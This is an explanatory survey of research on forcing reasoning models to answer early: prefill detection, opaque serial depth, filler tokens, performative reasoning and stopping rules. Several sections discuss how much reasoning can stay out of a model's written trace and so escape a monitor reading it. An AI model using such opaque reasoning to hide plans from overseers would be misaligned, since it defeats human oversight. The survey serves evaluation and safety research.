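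In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can recognise inserted text. They wrote 1,527 everyday preference questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters, and kept those on which a model made the same choice in all seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options, placing it in the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation.

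When asked afterwards whether any of the text had come from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its usual choice, depending on where they were. It never attributed its own text to someone else. It went back to its usual choice more often than it recognised inserted reasoning, in 48.6% of cases. Across models, recognising an insertion and departing from it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Recognition depended mainly on style, while departure depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. In a separate test on altered conversations, models asked only to continue almost never mentioned the change.

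It is unclear how far this applies to factual answers, because Wang and colleagues deliberately left out questions with a correct answer. An answer prefix such as "The answer is" also expresses no view for the model to depart from. The finding about style seems more likely to apply, since a stock sentence in the middle of a model's own trace could stand out, and a trace borrowed from another model could stand out more. But a model that abandons an inserted argument on a factual question may be responding only to an error in the argument. Continued reasoning after a closed block also does not require any awareness of the evaluator, since it could result from too little attention to one token.

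### Checking the replies

The easiest check is to count the tokens after the closed block and compare them with the length of a bare answer. A letter takes one token and a short number takes a few, so an average of 128 on multiple-choice questions is a strong sign that the model is still reasoning. A few very long replies can raise the average, so the evaluator should look at the whole distribution.

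Searching for a second end-of-thinking token takes little more effort, if the software keeps such tokens in the saved output. Finding one is strong evidence that the model went on reasoning, but finding none is only weak evidence that it stopped. Qwen3-14B never wrote one after an empty block, yet its replies averaged 2,903 tokens. Searching for words such as "Wait" has a similar weakness. The AdaptThink study reports how the original model replied after an empty block to questions that the trained 7B model chose to answer without thinking. These replies averaged 341 tokens, though fewer than 1% of them contained such words.

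Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the replies, or have another model read it and check some of that model's verdicts. The reader should look for any intermediate step that helps reach the answer, not just for doubts and corrections. On one set of replies, Zhu and colleagues' final labels agreed with independent human labels 98.2% of the time, so labelling is manageable once the criterion is clear.

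If the checks show reasoning in some replies, dropping those replies would skew the sample toward easy questions, because models go back to thinking more often on hard ones. It is safer to rerun every question with an answer prefix and a tight limit, or to keep all the replies and report the score as accuracy with the think block skipped.

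## What can a model answer before it has written any reasoning?

A model can answer some questions correctly even when an evaluator forces an answer after an empty think block. It has written no reasoning, but it processes the whole question before it produces the first token of its answer.

### The computation that remains

Most language models today are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, has about 60. The model processes all the question's tokens in parallel. At each layer, the computation for a token can use the previous layer's results for that token and every token before it. The answer starts after the question, so the computation for its first token can use the entire question.

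Within a forward pass, results can move only to higher layers or to later positions in the text. A result can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes a token, which the next pass takes as input. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows 1,000 passes in sequence, while a one-letter forced answer comes from a single pass.

A model can still take several steps in a single forward pass. Suppose it is asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Some layers can retrieve the age, 86, and later layers can use it to retrieve radon. If the age becomes available only in a late layer, too few layers may be left to find the element.

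Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how long such a chain of steps could be. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text, counted in simple operations such as adding two numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, their upper bound is

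11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This gives 11,522 steps for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072 tokens. A text 128 times as long has 128 times as many positions working in parallel, but the longest chain of steps grows by only about 1%. A trained model may use much less than this maximum.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open-weight models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But the limit depends on the architecture. A model that fed its internal state back to the bottom layer without writing a token could carry out long chains of reasoning before a forced answer.

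### Recall, guesses, memory and real steps

A model can give a correct forced answer without working through several steps. It may recall a fact, such as the capital of France, or guess well among the options.

A model may also answer correctly without reasoning because it has memorised the question. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning, got 80–90% of competition problems from MATH, AIME and AMC right. Its accuracy was unrelated to the problems' difficulty. A model solving problems in one pass should do worse on harder ones, so this is a strong sign of memorisation. MATH-500 is a selection from MATH, so a high forced-answer score on it may be weak evidence of what a model can work out.

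Partial memories can also mislead an evaluator. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without recalling her birth year or that year's host, because her name and the country often occur together in its training text, or because that country is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

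Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are good evidence of internal reasoning, since the model can't have seen the combination before. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store facts learned in brief fine-tuning differently from facts that appeared many times in its original training.

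In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions with two linked facts and 34% of those with three, compared with 31% and 7% for Opus 4 and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. With four linked facts, every model was at or near chance. If the number of layers in models has grown as slowly as Sheffield and colleagues found, much of this progress probably comes from models using their layers better.

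The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt prefilled the reply through an outside provider and marked a response wrong if it came back with reasoning. The prefill is an unusual input and may have lowered the score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the provider didn't return the reasoning.

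Retrieving the facts seems to account for much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put lookup tables for every step in the prompt and repeated the material, Opus 4.5 completed two and three steps perfectly and four steps correctly more than 75% of the time.

### A forecasting model that often keeps its first answer

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, forced answers from Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a reasoning model trained to predict news events. A typical question asks which court will hold a rapper's first hearing. The model has to give a short answer and the probability that the answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues forced an answer by inserting an empty think block and opening the answer field. They sampled ten forced and ten free replies per question.

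On the main test set of 302 questions, the forced answer matched the most common free answer 67% of the time. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. Free reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. The model stated almost the same confidence in both modes, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions.

Free answers to the same question vary, so a 67% match may still be consistent with an answer that was settled in advance. With the smaller 8B model from the same family, at most 66% of free replies to a question agreed with the most common one, even at the least random sampling setting, so some of the larger model's mismatches are probably ordinary variation. The model also rarely corrected a wrong answer by reasoning. In a related comparison that held the answer field fixed and varied only the think block, reasoning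 led to the right answer on 4% of the questions the model had got wrong when forced, and to the same wrong answer on 72%.

Sarfati and colleagues then used the forced answers to decide which questions needed reasoning. They took the eight most likely answers to each question, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and measured the spread with the entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two answers share it equally, and 2.08 if all eight do. The table divides the questions into thirds by H.

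| Spread of forced answers | Forced accuracy | Accuracy with free reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle third, but the gain is four points in the high third as well. About 100 questions in each group is too few to distinguish such small differences. The entropy does identify the questions the model is likely to get wrong.

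A simple classifier used this spread and similar measures to decide when the model should answer at once. It cut generated tokens by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning. That accuracy is less impressive because reasoning added so little to begin with. If the total gain is 1.9 points, skipping reasoning on a random 40% of questions lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points on average. The better evidence for the classifier is that it beat random skipping.

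Forecasting is probably a favourable case for forced answers. Most of the prompts already included summaries of retrieved news articles, so the model did not have to search for evidence. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when the correct answer appeared in those articles and only 26–33% of the time when it did not. Accuracy depends mostly on whether the model has the information, and further thinking cannot supply a missing article or remove the uncertainty about a future event. A mathematics problem, by contrast, usually contains all the information needed, but working out the answer may take many steps.

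### Meaningless tokens can raise the score

For the main experiment on filler tokens, Greenblatt assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems on which Opus 4.5's success rate fell as the problems got harder. The prompt included ten solved examples without any working, and the reply began with "Answer:". Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of the problems right, and 51.0% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem as filler. Rows of dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well.

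Greenblatt's prompt included a statement that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and this wording alone might have improved accuracy. To check, Greenblatt kept the statement but left out the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, close to the original score, so the filler tokens themselves seem to matter.

Stating the problem five times raised accuracy to 51.2%, and for weaker models repeats tended to work better than filler. Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from repeats but only about one from filler. A likely reason is that a model processes each token using only the text before it, so a second copy lets it process the opening words with the complete problem already in context.

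Written reasoning produced much larger gains. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems, a gain of about 45 points, compared with about six from filler. With longer filler, counting to 3,000, it still solved only 50.2%.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the effect in open-weight models on four kinds of task. They placed filler (dots, numbers or letters) between the question and the answer prefix. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a helpful amount of it.

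| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a retrieved name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Several made-up variables, each defined by the one before | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

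Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, was also tested with an empty think block. Filler raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% on adding two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations.

Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because at that point it has not yet seen the question. Brauer and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, they could read the first number from its activity early in the filler, the second later on, and the sum just before the answer. Replacing the stored activity at the filler positions with activity from another question made that other question's answer much more likely. The extra positions therefore hold intermediate results that affect the answer.

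Other experiments show that the effect is uneven. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tried counting tokens on 13 models. Opus 4.5 gained about 11 points on arithmetic and 10 on multiplying four-digit numbers, while none of the seven open-weight models clearly gained on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 1.8 points on arithmetic but gained 7.3 on multiplication. Lists of animals or fruits reduced one Qwen model's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers.

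Baherwani and colleagues also blocked the filler from drawing on any earlier text, and in one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the filler still helped. The model could not have been using the filler to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. Extra computation seems a good explanation for the gains on the tasks that Brauer and colleagues examined, but it doesn't explain every gain from filler.

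### Why the distance to the answer matters

Filler tokens add room for parallel work without adding layers. A model can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Applying a rule to its own output eight times can't in general be shortened this way, because each step needs the previous result. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that an idealised transformer with filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems. To go beyond that class, it has to repeat some of its layers or write intermediate results.

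Filler can still help when a chain of steps is short enough to fit within the model's layers, as in the equations above. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler, but at more positions with filler. The extra positions may make each step more reliable without allowing a longer chain.

A forced answer therefore depends on what stands between the question and the answer. If f is that text and s is the answer prefix, the evaluator measures

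P_forced(a | q, f, s)

and f is never quite empty. Formatting instructions, the markers that end the user's turn and an empty think block all add positions after the question. So does a wordy answer prefix. Moving a paragraph of instructions from before the question to after it could change the score even if every word stays the same.

Two evaluators who both report accuracy "without reasoning" may have given the model different amounts of text to process before answering. To compare models, they should keep the order and length of the prompt the same and report both. To find out how much a model can do without written reasoning, an evaluator should try different amounts of filler and repeat the problem different numbers of times, since the best setting varies. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% when Greenblatt added filler that counted to 100,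 but reached only 55.5% when the filler counted to 1,000.

### What a reader of the trace could miss

Reading traces for signs of dangerous plans works best when a task is too long for a model to do in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently long chains of reasoning must appear in the text. Forced answers help show which tasks are short enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. If a model answers 60% of two-step questions correctly before writing anything, a reader cannot count on finding the intermediate step in its trace.

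Sarfati and colleagues found more direct evidence of such omissions in the 8B forecasting model. They removed one news article at a time and compared the new forecasts and traces with the originals. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the trace changed no more than it would by chance. The comparison is rough because it measured overlap in wording and averaged only three replies per prompt, so some of the shifts in probability may also be chance. But it suggests that evidence can affect a forecast without visibly changing the written reasoning.

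A high forced score on questions that the model hasn't memorised shows that it can do the task without written reasoning. When it is free to reason, the model may still depend on its trace to work out the answer. The score is not evidence that the model is hiding anything. Models have so far succeeded on sums, short chains of facts and small systems of equations, while a plan to deceive an overseer would probably need many more dependent steps.

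A low forced score should reassure a safety evaluator only a little, because the same model may do better with repeats or filler in the prompt. Even the best score found is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers can also calculate the model's opaque serial depth, a check that does not depend on prompting. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers track and report it.

Researchers can sometimes read unwritten reasoning from a model's internal activity. Brauer and colleagues used another language model to interpret this activity and recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of the correctly answered examples. This required full access to the model and tasks whose hidden step was a single number or name. It is much less clear whether the method would find a goal or an intention to deceive, which may not correspond to any one word.

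## If a cut-off trace already yields the final answer, was the rest unnecessary?

When an evaluator cuts a trace early and forces an answer, the model often gives the same answer that it gave after the full trace. An early match is good evidence that the later text didn't change the answer in that run, but much weaker evidence that the model could do without the later text in general. Since 2023, researchers have argued for versions of the claim that the rest of the trace is unnecessary, and some now use this idea to shorten traces or to train models that write less.

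### The original test

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised the test for a chat model with 175 billion parameters, before reasoning models existed. The model reasoned only because its reply opened with "Let's think step by step", and it wrote about four sentences on average. The researchers cut this reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut and counted how often it matched the answer the model gave after its complete reasoning.

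To summarise the results, they plotted the match rate against the share of the reasoning kept and measured the area above the curve. The area is 0 if every cut gives the final answer, and it is larger when the answer settles later.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
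| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-ranked science tasks, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Lanham and colleagues inferred that when further sentences no longer change the answer, the conclusion was probably fixed before the model wrote them, which they call post-hoc reasoning. They did not treat the test as conclusive. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue, and the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

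The high match rate on ARC Easy mostly shows that the questions were easy. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, at least one of the two answers is wrong on at most 8% of the questions. The answers can differ only on those questions, so they must agree on at least 92%.

The table also gives an early reason to be cautious about this inference, since how often reasoning changes an answer is different from how much it improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. MMLU and HellaSwag have the same area over the curve, yet reasoning helped on one and hurt on the other.

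### Performative reasoning

Boppana and colleagues ran the test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall. After each paragraph of a trace, they used forced answers and probes to predict the model's final answer. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and name the answer the reasoning was leading to. This monitor could also reply that the text did not yet clearly indicate an answer.

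On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers and the probes already predicted the final answer well at the start of the trace, while the monitor matched them only much later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU-Redux pattern performative reasoning, because the text continues as if the question were open when the answer can already be read from the model.

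Their rate of performative reasoning compares how fast forced answers and the monitor improve over the trace. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, take its slope in every 5% of the trace, and average the difference between the slopes. Suppose forced answers match the final answer 80% of the time at the start and the monitor 20% of the time, and both rise in a straight line to 100% by the end of the trace. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.6.

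| Model and benchmark | Forced answer against monitor | Probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

R1's rate of 0.505 on MMLU-Redux means that the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than that of the forced answers, which had little room to improve, not that half of R1's reasoning is performative. Its rate of 0.010 on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that the monitor was about as accurate as the forced answers, because the rate would be zero even if forced answers were ahead by a constant 30 points. The rate also depends on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably lowers its early score and raises the rate.

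The results matter for oversight because, on easy questions, someone reading the trace may learn the answer well after it is available inside the model, even if the later text is useful.

How early the final answer can be predicted also depends on model size. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on R1's output. For the full R1, the probe predicted most final answers from the start. For the smallest model (1.5B), the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The 7B, 14B and 32B models were similar to one another. A likely explanation is that larger models can recall more of the answers and have less to work out.

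With the 14B and 32B models, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace than in the first, although the probe's predictions improved. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may reflect whatever calculation the model is in the middle of. A late mismatch therefore does not prove that the model was still undecided about its final answer.

They also used the probes to stop R1 early, taking the probe's answer as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and an 80% threshold on GPQA Diamond saved half. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. They also report savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy, probably at other thresholds. The saving of half the tokens on GPQA Diamond is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the rate, because R1's reasoning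 there counts as almost entirely genuine, yet half of it could be cut with little loss of accuracy.

### Tasks where the answer comes late

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that two small chat models from the Qwen 2.5 family rarely gave the final answer when stopped early. Garcia had them solve 200 GSM8K problems, stopped them after each step and immediately asked for the answer. The table shows how often this answer was correct.

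| Reasoning kept | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 step | 2% | 2% |
| 2 steps | 14% | 8% |
| 3 steps | 27% | 14% |
| 4 steps | 24% | 16% |
| All | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the 3B model could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B model could answer 4.1%. In a related experiment, Garcia gave a model increasingly long portions of a correct solution instead of its own. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 53% after three and 77% after four, and reached 99% only with the complete solution, which states the answer.

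These are not reasoning models, and both solved only about half of the problems even with their full reasoning. The larger one did worse than the smaller one, which suggests that the format or the scoring lowered the results. Checking for the answer after the first step is also a strict test, since a GSM8K problem usually needs several calculations. Still, the experiment doesn't contradict Boppana and colleagues, because a model can recall the answer to a history question at once but has to calculate the answer to a word problem. It also can't easily guess that answer without four options to choose from.

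On harder benchmarks, reasoning models also gain a lot from the later parts of their traces. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, forced answers from three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS models at every tenth of the trace and scored those answers against the correct ones.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no trace | GPQA Diamond, full trace | MMLU-Pro, no trace | MMLU-Pro, full trace |
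|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% | 54.4% | 40.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% | 49.0% | 43.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% | 62.5% | 50.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40.6% | 65.7% | 42.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3% | 73.1% | 46.4% | 79.4% |

The gains range from 18 to 33 points. Qwen3-8B had the smallest gains, but a formatting problem lowered its full-trace scores. Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the trace. Some of that late rise may come from traces that state their answer near the end, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the trace comes after the decision.

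Ballon and colleagues also checked that the models were using the content of the traces. When they replaced each trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed within about four points of the score without a trace. With a trace written for a different question, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 3. The question's own trace with its tokens shuffled raised accuracy by at most 11 points, so some of the benefit comes from the words that appear in the trace, but most of it depends on their order.

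Averages over several tasks can hide these differences. Datta and colleagues report that the forced answer changed during the trace for only 32% of queries to Qwen3-4B, and that after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But the share of queries whose answer never changed was very different from task to task:

| Task | Answer never changed | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
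| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% |
| Numerical answers | 19.4% | 23.5% |

The smoothing ignores a new answer unless it lasts for several sentences. The 32% figure seems to be smoothed, since weighting the tasks by their number of queries gives answer changes in 31% of cases with smoothing and 37% without. Nearly a third of the queries come from the tool task, where there was almost nothing to change. On the numerical problems alone, the answer changed at least once in about four out of five cases.

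### Eighty matches and twelve more correct answers

Even on a single task, a high match rate is compatible with a large benefit from reasoning. Suppose an evaluator cuts 100 traces early and finds that 80 of the forced answers match the final ones. The items might divide like this:

| Early forced answer | Final answer | Match | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | 62 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Yes | 18 |
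| Wrong | Right | No | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | No | 2 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | No | 4 |

The early answers are right on 62 + 2 = 64 items and the final answers on 62 + 14 = 76. The rest of the trace raises accuracy by 12 points and cuts the number of errors by a third, although it leaves four in five answers unchanged.

Reasoning can raise or lower accuracy only on items where the two answers differ. If the match rate is m, the change in accuracy therefore lies between −(1 − m) and +(1 − m). A match rate of 80% allows a change of up to 20 points in either direction. A match rate of 98% would be much more informative because it limits the change to two points.

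Datta and colleagues' results show the same thing on real questions. Qwen3-4B never changed its forced answer on 58.6% of the multiple-choice questions, but answering without any reasoning lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on those questions overall and by 60.3 points on the numerical problems.

A forced answer can stay the same throughout the trace and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues found that the final answer was correct only 5.2% of the time, but the forced answer never changed on 39.2% of the questions. So on at least 34% of all questions, the answer never changed and was wrong. The reasoning didn't help with these questions, but counting matches between forced and final answers would group them with the ones the model could already answer.

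The average gain also doesn't show how many answers got worse. When Ballon and colleagues compared forced answers before and after the full trace, 7–11% of the answers on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro went from right to wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's net gain of 33 points on MMLU-Pro therefore means that about 37–38% of its answers went from wrong to right.

### Early matches that are guesses

Some early answers match the final one by luck. Suppose a share k of the answers is already settled at the cut and the model guesses evenly among four options on the rest. The match rate is then

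m = k + (1 − k) / 4

and a match rate of 80% means that k is about 73%. Roughly 7 of the 80 matches are lucky guesses that later reasoning happened to confirm. If the model has already ruled out two options and guesses between the other two, k is only 60%, and 20 of the 80 matches are luck. In those cases the reasoning did the work of settling the answer, even though the letter stayed the same.

Recording only the top answer makes this worse, because a model counts as having answered A whether it gives A a probability of 0.30 or 0.97. Ballon and colleagues therefore recorded the probability of the eventual final answer at each cut, and found that it generally rose along the trace.

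Requiring high confidence throughout a trace gives a better estimate of how often an answer is settled early. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last in 215 of 522 R1 traces (41%) on MMLU-Redux. Signs of a change of course, such as backtracking or reconsidering, were about half as frequent in these traces as in the others (0.020 against 0.045 per step). This suggests that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty rather than just a habit of style.

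Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, draw the inference without any such requirement. They force an answer at every step and define the commitment point as the first step at which it is correct:

c = min{t : F(x, y₁…y_t) = a*}

Here x is the question, y₁…y_t is the trace up to step t, F gives the forced answer, and a* is the correct answer. They count every step after c as performative, because the correct answer was already available.

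But the first correct answer may not last. Datta and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed briefly and then changed back about twice per trace. If a model guessed independently and at random among four options at every cut, it would hit the correct answer within five cuts 76% of the time, and everything after that would count as performative. Real forced answers at neighbouring cuts are far from independent, so the error is probably smaller. Requiring the forced answer to stay correct from that step on would easily reduce it further.

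### Checks that rarely change the answer

Two of R1's traces from Boppana and colleagues illustrate why a probe's confidence doesn't show whether the rest of a trace was unnecessary either. In one, R1 is asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe is over 90% confident in one option before the trace begins and remains so throughout, while R1 writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. Most of that text was probably unnecessary.

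The other question asks what a print statement outputs in Python 3, but the statement uses Python 2 syntax. After R1 goes through the options, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 is about 90%. At step 38, R1 considers the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switch to a different answer. An evaluator who stopped at 90% confidence would have recorded the wrong answer.

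Before the trace is finished, nobody can be sure which of these cases it is. A check that changes the answer only one time in twenty may still be worth making, just as proofreading is worthwhile even though most sentences contain no mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many tokens each correction takes. If the later reasoning in the 100-item example takes 1,500 tokens per item, the 12 additional correct answers take 150,000 tokens, or 12,500 each. That may be too many for trivia questions but well worth using for a calculation that an engineer relies on.

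Ballon and colleagues found little sign in the models' own probabilities that checking an answer without changing it makes it more trustworthy. Confidence rose along the trace for wrong answers as well as right ones, and by the end it was almost the same for both in most models. Further reasoning seems to help by correcting some answers, not by adding confidence to the others.

### Stopping without knowing the final answer

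An evaluator with the complete trace can find the last change of answer and count the tokens after it, but a stopping rule has to decide while the model is still writing and the answer may still change. Datta and colleagues therefore describe their count as an upper bound on what an ideal rule could save.

They then tested practical stopping rules on Qwen3-4B. One rule used a probe, trained on all four tasks, to estimate how likely the current answer was to be the final one, and stopped the trace when that estimate was high enough. Another rule stopped at random, for comparison.

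| Task | Rule | Tokens saved per question | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Probe | 533 | 2.0 points |
| Multiple choice | Probe | 1,025 | 10.6 points |
| Multiple choice | Random | 513 | 4.5 points |
| Numerical answers | Probe | 502 | 1.3 points |
| Numerical answers | Probe | 861 | 7.7 points |
| Numerical answers | Probe | 1,048 | 19.2 points |
| Numerical answers | Random | 952 | 21.8 points |

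The probe can save about 500 tokens with little loss of accuracy, which shows that part of the trace is dispensable. But on numerical problems, the loss grows quickly beyond that point. The model wrote an average of 847 tokens after its last change of answer, and a rule with perfect foresight could skip those without changing any answers. The probe lost 7.7 points when it saved a similar number.

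In the 100-item example, a rule with perfect foresight stops early on the 80 matching items, lets the other 20 continue and keeps the full 76% accuracy. A rule that also stops 3 of the 14 rescued items too soon lowers accuracy to 73%, so errors on just 3 of the 100 items remove a quarter of the benefit of reasoning.

Another approach is to train the model to write less after it has reached an answer. Parekh and Goyal trained a probe to detect the steps they call performative, and withheld the reward for a correct answer when the probe classified the trace as mostly performative. On LiveCodeBench, the probe flagged 7.6% of traces after this training, compared with 26.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The effect on accuracy is unclear. Accuracy was higher at the best point during training (37% against 30%), but on the final test the model solved about 24 of 131 problems, against 28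 with ordinary training.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% and the traces became 19% shorter. But the probe had flagged only 0.6% of the traces from ordinary training, so there was little performative reasoning to remove and the improvement probably has another cause. Training this way may also change how the model reasons from the first sentence onward, so even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't show that an evaluator could safely have cut the original traces short.

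## Why can a model fail when forced and succeed when left to continue?

When forced to answer after the first tenth of a reasoning trace, a model often gives the wrong answer to a problem that it solves if left to continue from the same point. Wang and Zhu call this the detection–extraction gap and conclude that models "know the answer before they can say it". The gap is large and appears in every model they tested. Their conclusion has much weaker support, because a model that continues also does the remaining reasoning and may reach the answer only then.

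### Two tests from the same cut

In the forced test, Wang and Zhu take one greedy answer to each problem at each of their nine cuts, and that answer is either right or wrong. In the continuation test, they append nothing, sample eight independent continuations and record the share that end in the right answer. A problem passes if at least six of the eight are right, or seven for models with thinking mode off. The share is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight samples. If a continuation has a 75% chance of being right, the standard error of the share is about 15 percentage points.

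The experiments used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. All three models took MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and the two Qwen models also took HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of MATH-500 problems passed the continuation test at the 10% cut, but only 34% of forced answers were right. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 92.4% and 22.0%. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the models on full traces (96%), so its low forced score doesn't mean the problems were too hard for it.

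Forced answers improve quickly as the trace goes on. The table gives the gap on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 54 | 44 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 51 | 40 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 41 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70 | 55 | 38 | 12 | 6 |

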